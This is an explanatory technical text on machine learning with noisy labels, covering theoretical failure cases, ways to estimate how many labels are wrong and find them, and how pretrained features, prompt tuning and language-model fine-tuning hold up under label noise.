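Noise that depends on the input can also make a learner choose the wrong rule, even when each input's true class is unambiguous. Angluin and Laird give an example with two inputs, a and b, which both belong to the positive class. Input a makes up 10% of the data and has a wrong label 60% of the time, while input b makes up 90% and has a wrong label 48% of the time. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that classifies input a as negative and input b as positive disagrees with only 47.2%, so the learner chooses it, even though fewer than half of all labels are wrong.

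Zhu and colleagues estimated how often human errors change an image's most likely class in the "worst" version of CIFAR-10N. They trained one simple classifier on the clean labels and another on the crowd workers' labels, then compared their predicted probabilities. They conjecture that the most likely class differs for at most 4% of images, even though 40.21% of the labels are wrong. If that is right, ignoring the noise could lower accuracy by only a few points on this set, far less than the 15 points that an ordinary network loses.

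### Why large networks lose the guarantee

The upper bound of Zhu and colleagues is useful only when the capacity V is small compared with the number of examples. An image network that can fit 50,000 random labels has too large a capacity for this. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the classical bounds become vacuous for modern networks because the model classes are so large. With V = 50,000, ten classes, 50,000 examples and no noise, the explicit formula in Zhu and colleagues' proof shows only that the excess error is below 44, when it cannot exceed 1. The constants are so loose that the limit is still above 6 with V = 1,000. The theorem is a better guide to how error changes with noise and data than to how large the error is.

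In practice, this problem appears as memorisation. Angluin and Laird's learner finds the correct rule because no rule on its list can fit the random errors. A large network can fit them all, so counting disagreements with the labels no longer separates good parameter settings from bad ones. Zhu and colleagues accept that ignoring the noise while training a whole large network usually does worse than specialised methods, and they recommend ignoring it only when training a simple classifier on pretrained features.

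More data does not necessarily solve the problem either. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sort learning methods by what happens to their test error as the training set grows without limit while the noise rate stays fixed:

- In benign overfitting, the error falls to the lowest achievable level, even though the method fits every training label.
- In tempered overfitting, it settles above that level but below the error of random guessing.
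- In catastrophic overfitting, it rises to that of random guessing, 1 − 1/K.

Nearest-neighbour classification illustrates the difference. A method that copies the label of the single closest training example is tempered, because that label is wrong with probability η however many examples there are. If the method instead takes a vote among a number of neighbours that grows slowly with the data set, the errors average out and the test error falls to the lowest achievable level.

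Networks trained until they fit every label behave like a single-nearest-neighbour classifier. Mallinar and colleagues trained such networks to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, varying the share of flipped labels and the size of the training set. The error on clean test data did not fall to zero as the training set grew. In their classification experiments, it approached a linear relation to the share of flipped labels, with ten more points of noise adding about ten points of error. The CIFAR-10 baselines in the previous section follow roughly the same pattern.

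Stopping training at the best moment changed the outcome on a two-class version of SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits. Test error then approached zero as the training set grew, even with many flipped labels. With enough data, the peak accuracy before memorisation thus seems close to the best achievable. The experiments used data sets of moderate size, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether networks overfit benignly or catastrophically on other tasks.

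The limit can be calculated for kernel regression, a simpler method that predicts with a weighted combination of the training labels. With a Laplace-type kernel and inputs of dimension d, the squared error settles at (1 + 1/d) times the noise variance, so noise does less damage in high dimensions. With a Gaussian kernel, the error grows without limit. Adding a fixed penalty on the size of the solution makes both benign. The calculation relies on an approximation from statistical physics, but simulations agree with it.

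### Linear models and convex losses

A small model class avoids memorisation but can still fail. The guarantees above apply to a learner that minimises the number of errors. Since that is usually infeasible, real learners minimise a smoother loss, typically a convex one, because gradient descent can then find the linear model with the lowest loss. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010) proves that this substitution can ruin the result. Boosters combine many simple classifiers into a weighted vote, which is a linear model.

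The theorem covers every smooth convex loss that slopes downwards when the score for the given label is zero and tends to zero as that score grows. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) lists the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, as one of these losses. For any such loss and any noise rate above 0% and below 50%, there is a data set that a linear classifier can learn perfectly from clean labels, but on which the linear classifier with the lowest loss on the noisy labels gets half the examples wrong.

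The data set has only four examples, all positive. They are points in the plane, one at (1, 0), two at (γ, −γ) and one at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small number that depends on the loss and the noise rate. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of the two coordinates. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate gets all four examples right.

With the logistic loss, 10% noise and γ = 0.0315, the average loss at the point (1, 0) is lowest when the score is ln 9, about 2.2, because higher scores add more loss on the wrongly labelled copies than they remove from the correctly labelled ones. This keeps the first weight small, so it adds almost nothing to the scores of the three points near the origin. The learner can reduce the loss there only through the second weight. Raising that weight lowers the loss for (γ, 5γ) more than it raises the loss for the two points at (γ, −γ). The total loss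 is lowest with weights of about 2.6 and 5.8, which give both points at (γ, −γ) a score of −0.1 and so the wrong class.

Long and Servedio also proved that neither early stopping nor a limit on the total size of the weights removes the problem. They note that the problem depends on the linear form, since a more flexible model could give every example a suitably low confidence and get all of them right. In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) kept the convex losses and the boosting scheme but used richer models, including decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. On Long and Servedio's data, these models reached the best possible classifier at every noise level below 50%.

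The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect this particular failure in a large network, which is more flexible than a linear model. A linear classifier on fixed features could still fail this way, but the example needs points at very different distances from the origin, and good features may rarely produce such points. Using a different loss can also avoid the failure. The boosting method in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) minimises a worst-case error instead of a convex potential, and with enough data, uniform symmetric noise below 50% does not affect its error. Some symmetric losses have a similar property.

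### Noise with a known structure

The lower bound of Zhu and colleagues describes the worst case over all noise with a given signal strength, including noise that gives an input the same label whatever its true class. No method could undo such noise. Real noise may have structure that a learner can use, and then ignoring the noise may be far from optimal.

Suppose the learner knows that 40% of trucks are labelled "automobile" and that there are no other errors. For the blurred picture above, the label "truck" has probability 0.48. Only trucks receive that label, and they keep it 60% of the time, so the probability of a truck is 0.48/0.6 = 0.8. The learner therefore picks the correct class, which it would have missed if it had ignored the noise. It still needs more examples to estimate the 0.48 accurately than it would need with clean labels. For random flips between two classes, even a learner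 that knows the noise rate η needs more examples by a factor of order 1/(1 − 2η)².

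## Measuring how many labels are wrong, and which ones

The easiest way to estimate the noise rate is to check some labels by hand. Estimating it from a trained model takes one training run, or none if the model already exists. More elaborate methods need several runs, but they also produce a list of examples whose labels may be wrong.

### Relabelling a random sample

A developer can draw examples at random, ask someone careful to label them again, and count how many of the original labels were wrong. If 30 of 200 are wrong, the estimate is 15%. Its standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85/200), or about 2.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 20%. The size of the full data set hardly affects the interval. Narrowing it to two points either side would take about 1,200 relabelled examples.

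A sample of 200 is enough to distinguish mild noise from severe noise, but not to show which classes the errors are in. With ten classes, it contains about 20 examples of each, and three errors in 20 are consistent with a noise rate between 5% and 36%. Estimating the full transition matrix requires far more labels or a model.

Checking a larger sample does not correct the estimate if the new annotators share the biases of the old ones. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong and the checker repeats 40% of those mistakes. The measured error rate will be about 12%, however many examples the checker sees. The CIFAR-10N labels show that people do err on the same images. Each of its three workers was wrong about 17.7% of the time. A majority vote can fail only when at least two of the three are wrong, which would happen on 8.3% of images if their errors were independent. The majority vote was wrong on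 9.0%.

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, showed each suspect label to five workers and found that even a unanimous correction was sometimes wrong. Expert reviewers who cannot see the existing labels probably repeat fewer of the errors in them.

### Counting disagreements early in training

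Networks fit correct labels before wrong ones, so a developer can estimate the noise rate by counting how many training labels differ from the network's predictions early in training. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, using networks pretrained on ImageNet. On 5,000 training images from the "worst" version of CIFAR-10N, 39.4% of the labels were wrong. After two epochs, the network's predictions differed from 39.5% of the labels. After 40 epochs they differed from only 0.6%, because the network had memorised nearly all the errors.

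The near-perfect match owes something to luck. On five other noisy versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this network's early count was 0.7 to 2.6 points too high, because the network's own mistakes add to it. Suppose the network picks the wrong class for a share e of the images, independently of the label errors. Under symmetric noise, it then disagrees with a share

η + e(1 − ηK/(K − 1))

of the labels. With ten classes, 20% noise and a network that is wrong on 10% of images, the count would be 27.8%.

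The method therefore needs a network that is already accurate after an epoch or two. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, the network's predictions differed from 8.8% of the labels after two epochs because it had not yet learned every class. On Food-101, which contains food photographs in 101 classes, the predictions differed from about 53% of the labels when 39.8% were wrong. CIFAR-10H records many people's answers for each CIFAR-10 image, and Li and colleagues used one random answer per image as the label. The predictions differed from 27% of these labels when only 5.2% were wrong. A network trained from scratch would usually be less accurate at this stage, making the overestimate larger.

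Training accuracy indicates whether the count is likely to be too high or too low. If the network predicts almost every training label, it has probably memorised the errors and the count is too low. Counting disagreements on examples held out of training avoids this problem. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, these counts overestimated the noise rate by 0.6 to 3.9 percentage points. But the held-out images must resemble the training images. When Li and colleagues added random pixel noise to them, the overestimate grew to between 13 and 19 points, although the labels had not changed.

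The noise rate can also be roughly estimated without a classifier, using features from a model trained without labels. If two images with neighbouring features belong to the same class, their labels match under symmetric noise with probability (1 − η)² + η²/(K − 1). For ten classes, this is 64% at 20% noise and 38% at 40%. *XMix* (2026) measures how often neighbours' labels match and compares the result with CIFAR-10 at known noise levels. This sorts a data set into low, moderate, high or extreme noise but does not give an exact rate.

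### Auditing a model that has memorised its labels

Sometimes the only model available has already finished training. Its predictions then match the wrong labels, and its loss on them is low. Li and colleagues look instead at how each example would change the network's parameters. Their audit needs the trained model and its labelled training examples, and has five steps:

1. For each example, compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for certain parameters in the last four blocks of the network. Take the absolute values and divide them by their sum. The result, which they call the gradient allocation, records where the example would change the network but not by how much.
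2. Average the allocations of all examples that carry the same label, to get one typical allocation per class.
3. For each example, find the other class whose average its allocation most resembles, measured by the cosine of the angle between them.
4. Compute the example's allocation again, as if that other class were its label.
5. Score both labels. A label's score is the similarity to its own class average minus the highest similarity to any other class average. Flag the example if the alternative label scores higher.

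The share of flagged examples is the estimate of the noise rate, and each flag comes with a proposed correction.

The method works after memorisation because of the division in step 1. The gradient for a label y equals 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to that label, multiplied by a term for the contrast between y and the other classes. As the network fits a wrong label, 1 − p_y shrinks towards zero, so the gradient almost vanishes. Dividing by the total cancels this factor and leaves a quantity that depends on both the image and the label. A cat labelled "dog" produces the internal activity of a cat and the error signal of a dog, so it resembles neither class, whereas the same image labelled "cat" resembles other cats.

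Researchers often compare scores for finding wrong labels by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On the worst CIFAR-10N labels, after the network had fitted 99% of the errors, the audit had an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.757 for the ordinary loss. With symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the audit's AUC was 0.995 at noise rates of both 20% and 60%.

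For a list of flags, two other measures matter. Precision is the share of flagged labels that are really wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that the method flags. On the worst CIFAR-10N labels, the audit had a precision of 97% and a recall of about 72%. These two figures also determine the noise estimate:

share flagged = noise rate × recall / precision

Here the share of labels flagged is 39.4% × 0.72/0.97, or about 29%. This estimate is too low because the audit missed many errors but flagged few correct labels. Whenever recall is below precision, the share flagged is a lower bound on the noise rate. With one of the networks on CIFAR-10, the share flagged was between 54% and 96% of the true rate, and at least 93% of the flagged labels were wrong.

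The missed errors are mostly confusions between similar classes. In CIFAR-100N, the audit caught 54% of the wrong labels that fell outside the true class's broader group, but only 28% of those within it, such as one kind of tree labelled as another. It therefore estimated the noise rate at 19.2%, when the true rate was 41.3%. Errors on hard images are also easy to miss. On CIFAR-10H, the audit caught 39% of the wrong labels on images where at least 90% of people had chosen the true class, but no more than 18% on other images.

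The lower bound is less dependable on text. For a data set of question pairs with 38.8% wrong labels, five training runs of the same language model gave estimates of 2.3%, 46.7%, 39.2%, 3.6% and 33.8%, two of which are above the true rate. Across nine text settings, the average AUC was 0.723, higher than for other scores from the final model but much lower than on images.

The audit takes 14 to 27 seconds for 5,000 images on one graphics processor. A developer who trains the model can instead save an early copy and use its plain loss, which is simpler and works as well. On the worst CIFAR-10N labels, the loss after two epochs had an AUC of 0.980, higher than the audit achieved on the finished model.

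### Confident learning

Confident learning estimates the noise rate, which classes are confused with which, and which examples may be mislabelled, all together. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, first split the training set into four parts. They train four networks, each on three of the parts, and use each network to predict the labels of the part it did not see. Every example therefore gets class probabilities from a network that could not have memorised its label.

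The next step sets each class's threshold to the average probability of that class among the examples labelled with it. Suppose the thresholds are 0.7 for cat, 0.8 for dog and 0.5 for fox. An image labelled "cat" with probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 passes only the dog threshold, so it counts as a dog labelled "cat". An image with probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 passes none, so it is not counted. If an image passes several thresholds, it counts for the most probable of those classes. Each class has its own threshold because networks are often more confident about some classes than others, and a single threshold would assign too many images to the classes that tend to get high probabilities.

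The counts form a matrix. In this invented example, 1,000 images carry 400 "cat", 400 "dog" and 200 "fox" labels, and 700 of them pass a threshold:

| Given label | Probably cat | Probably dog | Probably fox | Total counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 240 | 60 | 0 | 300 |
| Dog | 30 | 270 | 0 | 300 |
| Fox | 0 | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Each row is then scaled up to the number of images that carry the label:

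| Given label | Truly cat | Truly dog | Truly fox | Total labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 320 | 80 | 0 | 400 |
| Dog | 40 | 360 | 0 | 400 |
| Fox | 0 | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The off-diagonal entries add up to 140, which gives a noise rate of 14%. Dividing each column by its total gives the probability of each label for that true class. For example, 80 of the 460 dogs, or 17%, have the label "cat". The resulting table is an estimate of the transition matrix, though here the true classes are in the columns.

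Several methods turn the counts into a list of images that are probably mislabelled. The simplest flags every image counted off the diagonal, 100 in this case. MIT's *Label Errors and Confident Learning* teaches a simplified version of another, which uses the scaled matrix to set how many images to flag in each off-diagonal cell. Here it flags the 80 images labelled "cat" that look most like dogs.

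Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others under three conditions. The noise must depend only on the class, the correct label must be the most common one for each class, and errors in the predicted probabilities must not push examples across a threshold. Human errors break the first condition because they also depend on the image.

In practice, the method was not exact even with artificial class-dependent noise. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels wrong, the list from the count matrix had a recall of 86% and a precision of 67%. By the formula above, the list would contain about 26% of all labels. The scaled matrix had a reported typical error of 0.004 per entry. That is almost as large as the average off-diagonal entry at 40% noise, which is 0.0044 (0.40 spread over 90 cells).

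The main drawback is the extra training. On CIFAR-10, cross-validation took about an hour, and finding the errors took less than a minute. Li and colleagues needed about 23 minutes with pretrained networks. In their tests, the number of labels confident learning flagged was on average 93% of the number that were wrong, compared with 74% for their own audit. But its precision was lower, at 85% against 94%. It also flagged 4.6% of the original CIFAR-100 labels, so its estimate of how many labels are wrong is not a safe lower bound.

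The thresholds can also miss too many wrong labels. According to *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026), confident learning found only 42.3% of the mislabelled chest X-rays in one small medical set. It often ranked suspicious examples about as well as the paper's own method did, so the problem was mainly its threshold. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) found in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* that detection improved when they first calibrated the model, which means adjusting its probabilities to match how often it is right.

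### Comparing the detection methods

Published methods differ in many details, which makes it hard to see why one beats another. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, reduced most of them to three choices:

- **Which predictions to use.** They can come from a network that trained on the example, or from one that did not see it, as in cross-validation.
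- **How to measure disagreement with the label.** Options include cross-entropy, a simple check of whether the predicted class differs, and the logit margin. This margin is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the given label.
- **How to combine the epochs.** A method can use the last epoch alone, average the disagreement over all epochs, or average the predicted probabilities first and then measure disagreement.

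For a fair comparison, each method flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels and was scored on the share of wrong labels it missed. Each missed error then corresponds to one false alarm, so precision and recall are equal. A miss rate of 28%, for example, means that 28% of the flagged labels were correct. In practice, a developer would first have to estimate the noise rate to decide how many examples to flag.

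The most reliable combination was the logit margin on probabilities averaged over all epochs. The table gives miss rates in percent. The "Best confident learning" column shows the best result on each row from four variants with cross-validation, and the last column shows the best result from all the methods tested. In "pairflip" noise, all the mislabelled examples from a given class get the same wrong label.

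| Data set and noise rate | Loss at last epoch | Margin on averaged probabilities | Best confident learning | Best of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 9.0 | 7.2 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| CIFAR-10, pairflip 20% | 13.3 | 6.1 | 23.1 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-100, pairflip 20% | 49.3 | 17.7 | 37.7 | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10N aggregate, 9% | 33.9 | 23.4 | 29.5 | 23.4 |
| CIFAR-10N worst, 40% | 15.8 | 12.6 | 16.5 | 12.6 |
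| Clothing1M, 38% | 32.3 | 28.4 | 33.1 | 28.4 |
| Food-101N (web labels), 19% | 43.8 | 35.1 | 44.5 | 33.1 |

Averaging over epochs works because it includes the network's predictions from before it memorised the label. Suppose a cat has the label "dog". For the first seven of ten epochs, the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.80 and "dog" 0.10. For the last three, it gives them 0.02 and 0.97. The last epoch alone suggests that the label is correct. But the averages are 0.57 for "cat" and 0.36 for "dog", so the example still looks suspicious. The margin also compares the label with the highest-scoring other class, which is why it helps most when errors go to one particular class.

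No method was best on every dataset. On Food-101N, cross-entropy on the averaged probabilities missed fewer errors than the margin did. A method that groups examples by their loss over time did best on several tables of numerical data but badly on many of the image sets.

Cross-validation did not bring a consistent gain either. When the margin was averaged over epochs, it raised the miss rate on CIFAR-10 with pairflip noise from 8.3% to 18.7%. Pickler and colleagues suggest that this is because each network has less data to learn from, and because scores from different networks may not be comparable. Cross-validation did help methods that rely on a single epoch when the network had already memorised many wrong labels. This fits the experiments on early disagreement. A developer who can record the whole training run usually doesn't need cross-validation, but one who has only a finished model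 may.

Real errors were harder to find than artificial ones. The best method missed 7% of symmetric errors on CIFAR-10 at 20% noise, but 23% of the errors in the aggregate human labels and 28% in Clothing1M. For one class in the Clothing1M sample, which had 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, most methods did no better than random choice. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports a similar gap in object detection, where labels also include the position of each object.

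Ambiguous images cause false alarms too. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an aerial photograph that is correctly labelled "meadow" but looks like a forest. Every correction method tested in the paper initially treated the label as suspect.

### From a list of flags to a noise rate

People need to check at least some of the flagged labels before the list can support a defensible estimate of how many are wrong. Confident learning flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 labels in ImageNet's validation set, and Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had workers review all the flagged labels. The workers rejected 2,916 of them, so the flags had a precision of 54%. If the reviewers were right, at least 5.8% of the validation labels were wrong. Precision has to be measured separately for each data set because it varies widely. It was 15% on the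 handwritten digits of MNIST and 90% on a set of audio clips.

Checking only the flagged labels gives a lower bound on the noise rate, because it leaves out the errors that the method missed. To estimate those, the developer must also check some unflagged labels. Suppose a method flags 12% of a data set. A reviewer checks 50 flagged labels and finds 40 wrong, then checks 150 unflagged labels and finds 6 wrong. Wrong labels in the flagged part make up 0.12 × 0.80 = 9.6% of the data set, and those in the rest make up 0.88 × 0.04 = 3.5%, so the noise rate is about 13.1%. The method's recall is 9.6/13.1, or 73%.

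With 200 checks, this gives an interval of about 3.1 points either side, compared with 4.7 for a simple random sample of the same size. If the detection method is poor, the interval is wider but the estimate is still valid, because the checks on unflagged labels account for the errors it missed.

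## Starting from pretrained features

A small classifier has little capacity to memorise wrong labels, but it is accurate only if its inputs already separate the classes. A network trained earlier on other data, or without labels, can supply such inputs. The developer passes every image through this network, keeps the numbers it produces near its last layer (the pretrained features), and trains a small classifier on them using the noisy labels. The network stays frozen, so the wrong labels cannot distort the features.

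### A linear classifier on frozen features

Zhu and colleagues proposed this as a way to apply their theory that a learner can often ignore the noise. They took features from DINOv2, an image model that Meta trained without labels on a large collection of pictures, and used them to train a linear classifier with cross-entropy, which is logistic regression. One version of DINOv2 produces 768 numbers per image, so a ten-class linear classifier that takes them as input has 7,690 parameters, far too few to fit arbitrary labels for 50,000 images. They chose the penalty on large weights and the number of training steps by cross-validation on the noisy labels, so they needed no clean labels.

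Under symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 99.3% with the original labels to 99.1% with 40% of labels wrong and 98.8% with 70% wrong. It then dropped to 95.5% at 80%, 76.9% at 85% and 10.1% at 90%, the threshold for ten classes.

The table compares the method with four specialised methods on human labelling errors. Together, these four held the top three places for every label set on the public CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N leaderboard. The last two rows use the same linear classifier on weaker features. All figures are test accuracy in percent.

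| Method | CIFAR-10N aggregate | CIFAR-10N random 1 | CIFAR-10N worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, DINOv2 features | 98.7 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 83.2 |
| ProMix | 97.7 | 97.4 | 96.3 | 73.8 |
| ILL | 96.4 | 96.1 | 93.6 | 68.1 |
| PLS | 96.1 | 95.9 | 93.8 | 73.3 |
| DivideMix | 95.0 | 95.2 | 92.6 | 71.1 |
| Linear, features trained on ImageNet labels | 89.2 | 88.6 | 85.3 | 62.9 |
| Linear, features trained on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images | 91.8 | 91.7 | 87.8 | 58.0 |

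The linear classifier on DINOv2 features had the highest accuracy in every case except on the worst labels, where ProMix was 0.6 points ahead. Replacing cross-entropy with the sigmoid loss, which limits how much any one label can contribute to the total loss, raised the linear classifier to 96.7% on the worst labels, slightly above ProMix. But the sigmoid loss lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100N by about one point, and a developer without clean labels might not know which loss to use.

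### How much the outside data contributes

The comparison is uneven because DINOv2 had learned from a vast number of other images, while the specialised methods had only the CIFAR training set. This outside data accounts for the whole lead, as the bottom row of the table shows. That row gives results for a linear classifier on features from a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR images without labels. It was less accurate than all four specialised methods on every label set, and on CIFAR-100N it was ten points behind the weakest of them.

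Without outside data, pretrained features still improve on ordinary training with little extra effort. The linear classifier on CIFAR-only features reached 87.8% on the worst labels, where Wei and colleagues got 77.7% from a network trained from scratch with plain cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100N the gain was only about 2.5 points. The networks were different, so these gaps are approximate.

The objection matters more for comparing methods than for choosing one. Someone labelling photographs of everyday objects can download DINOv2 and has no reason not to use it, but a fair comparison would give the specialised methods pretrained features too.

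### Pretraining on the noisy set's own images

When no suitable pretrained model exists, a developer can train one on the noisy data set's images without using their labels. One common method, SimCLR, makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping it and shifting its colours, and trains the network to give the two copies similar features and different images dissimilar ones.

Szczeinca, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025), in *Pre-Train To Gain*, measured how much pretraining helps by itself. They pretrained a small ResNet-18 network for 100 epochs without labels, then trained the whole network for 10 epochs on the noisy labels with plain cross-entropy. The comparison network was trained only for the 10 labelled epochs. The table shows clean accuracy under symmetric noise. The CIFAR-100 figures use Barlow Twins, a related pretraining method that did better on that dataset.

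| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, from scratch | CIFAR-100, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3 | 88.6 | 56.2 | 62.8 |
| 20% | 80.4 | 86.5 | 50.0 | 58.1 |
| 40% | 73.0 | 82.8 | 41.4 | 53.1 |
| 60% | 59.5 | 77.5 | 27.4 | 45.3 |
| 80% | 27.3 | 57.2 | 9.7 | 30.9 |

Pretraining helped more as the noise increased. The gains were smaller with human errors: about six points on the worst CIFAR-10N labels and under four on CIFAR-100N. Some of the gain probably comes from the extra training time, because the baselines were trained from scratch for only ten epochs, which leaves a network well below the accuracy it could reach even on clean labels. But when Szczeinca and colleagues extended the labelled stage to 100 epochs on CIFAR-100 with 60% noise, the pretrained network still reached a higher accuracy, which then declined more slowly.

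Szczeinca and colleagues also compared SimCLR pretraining with starting from ImageNet weights. On CIFAR-10, the two were within a point of each other up to 40% noise, but SimCLR was ahead by 3.5 points at 60% and 23 points at 80%. The ImageNet start was still 14.5 points better than training from scratch at 60% noise, so the researchers overstate their results when they write that ImageNet weights offer little or no advantage over scratch at high noise. On Clothing1M, 20 epochs of SimCLR were enough to overtake the ImageNet start.

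The method needs many images. In an image segmentation task with about 1,500 training images, ImageNet weights did much better than pretraining on those images, and doing both in turn did best. The method also takes computing time: on CIFAR, 100 epochs of pretraining took about four hours on a fraction of one GPU, compared with ten minutes for the labelled stage.

### Freezing the network or fine-tuning it

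Szczeinca and colleagues fine-tuned the network, meaning they trained all of it on the noisy labels. To test whether this is a good idea, Zhu and colleagues first fitted the linear classifier, then continued training the entire network on the same labels. Each cell below gives the accuracy with frozen features, followed by the accuracy after fine-tuning.

| Starting network | CIFAR-10, original labels | CIFAR-10N aggregate (9% wrong) | CIFAR-10N worst (40% wrong) | CIFAR-100N (40% wrong) |
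|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 90.2 / 95.9 | 89.2 / 92.0 | 85.3 / 71.9 | 62.9 / 63.9 |
| ResNet-50, unlabelled CIFAR-10 images | 92.5 / 94.1 | 91.8 / 89.1 | 87.8 / 65.0 | 58.0 / 54.5 |
| DINOv2, small version | 96.1 / 98.2 | 94.8 / 93.3 | 91.1 / 67.4 | 72.5 / 64.8 |

With the original labels, fine-tuning raised every network's accuracy by two to six points. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, it lowered accuracy by 13 to 24 points, because the networks had enough capacity to memorise the errors. The noise level at which fine-tuning stopped helping depended on the network. It still helped the ImageNet network at 9% noise and made no difference at about 17%, but it already harmed the other two at 9%.

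Short fine-tuning is less risky. Szczeinca and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 for only ten epochs on EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures of land use. The fine-tuned model beat a linear classifier on frozen DINOv2 features by 2.3 points with clean labels, 1.9 at 20% symmetric noise and 0.4 at 40%. Longer training can still do harm, as it did for the pretrained network of Jiang and colleagues at 80% noise.

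### Prompt tuning

Models that connect images with text allow a third option. CLIP, the best known, was trained to give an image and its caption similar features. It can classify images with no training on the new task, which is called zero-shot classification. The developer writes a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for each class, and the model picks the phrase whose features are closest to the image's. In prompt tuning, the developer replaces the words around the class name with a few adjustable vectors and trains only those, keeping the image and text networks frozen.

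Wu, Tian and colleagues found that prompt tuning with a few examples per class is highly robust to label noise (*Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?*, 2023). They attribute this to CLIP's strong pretrained features and to the fixed class names, which limit how far a wrong label can move the prompt. *NLPrompt* (2024) cites earlier evidence that prompt tuning also withstands noise better than adapter tuning, which adds small trainable modules to the frozen model.

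Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision–Language Models*, reached a less favourable conclusion by training for 50 epochs on whole training sets instead of a few examples. On Stanford Cars, CLIP was 65.3% accurate without tuning (zero-shot). Ordinary prompt tuning raised this to 71.6% when 40% of the labels were wrong at random, but lowered it to 61.8% at 60% noise and 40.5% at 80%. Errors that relabelled each class as one particular other class did more damage, lowering accuracy to 60.0% when they affected 30% of the labels. Averaged over nine data sets, prompt tuning with 40% of such errors gave 54.8%, compared with 62% to 63% for zero-shot CLIP. Tuning can still help under heavy noise where CLIP starts out poor. On EuroSAT, it raised accuracy from 42.9% to 76.0% with 80% of the labels wrong at random.

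The decline comes from training a confident model with cross-entropy. The total size of the gradient on the class scores is 2(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the label. If CLIP is nearly certain that a picture labelled "dog" shows a car, p is close to 0 and the gradient is close to its maximum of 2. The labels that CLIP considers least likely therefore change the prompt the most. Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, add that freezing everything except the prompt concentrates these updates on a few vectors. Having few parameters makes it harder to memorise individual pictures, but the prompt as a whole can still drift.

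Li, Qi and colleagues fix this by applying the softmax function twice before taking the logarithm. The gradient then shrinks towards zero when the model is confident in a class other than the label, so examples whose labels conflict with CLIP's most confident predictions have almost no effect on training. This raised average accuracy from 54.8% to 79.3% with 40% one-directional errors, but by only three points with 40% symmetric noise. For the same reason, the method will also tend to ignore correct labels for images that CLIP confidently misclassifies.

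### Text classifiers and language models

Most text classifiers also start from a pretrained model, and experiments on them show the same difference between artificial and realistic errors as the image studies. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT, a language model widely used for classification, and stopped training when accuracy on a noisy validation set peaked. On AG-News, a set of news articles in four topics, making 70% of the labels wrong at random lowered accuracy by only about ten points, even though the labels carry no information when 75% are wrong.

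BERT did much worse on Hausa news topics, where simple rules had produced the labels and about half were wrong. Its accuracy was up to 35 points lower than with correct labels. The rules help explain the drop, since one of them assigned the topic "Africa" using a list of African countries and capitals. Its mistakes therefore follow particular words, which BERT can learn as easily as the real topic. The loss separated right from wrong labels with an AUC above 0.90 under random noise, but much less well under the rule-based noise. The Hausa set also had only 2,045 training texts, compared with 108,000 for AG-News, so the kind of noise may not explain the whole difference.

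Four specialised methods helped little, even though two of them received the true error rates. The best beat ordinary fine-tuning by less than 4 points under random noise and less than 1.5 under rule-based noise. *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023) treated BERT's robustness to random noise as settled and tested only more realistic noise.

Random label flips also affect larger language models. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports experiments with three models on Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative. The table shows the models' accuracy on correctly labelled reviews after fine-tuning.

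| Model | Parameters | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 | 0.5 billion | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

With two classes and 40% of labels flipped, the correct label leads the wrong one by only 20 percentage points, down from 100, so a steep fall in accuracy is unsurprising. The largest model lost the least, but the smallest did better than the middle one, so size alone does not predict robustness. Llama-2 also scored higher with 30% of labels flipped than with none, which suggests that differences of a few points are partly due to chance. All three models are old by the standards of 2026.

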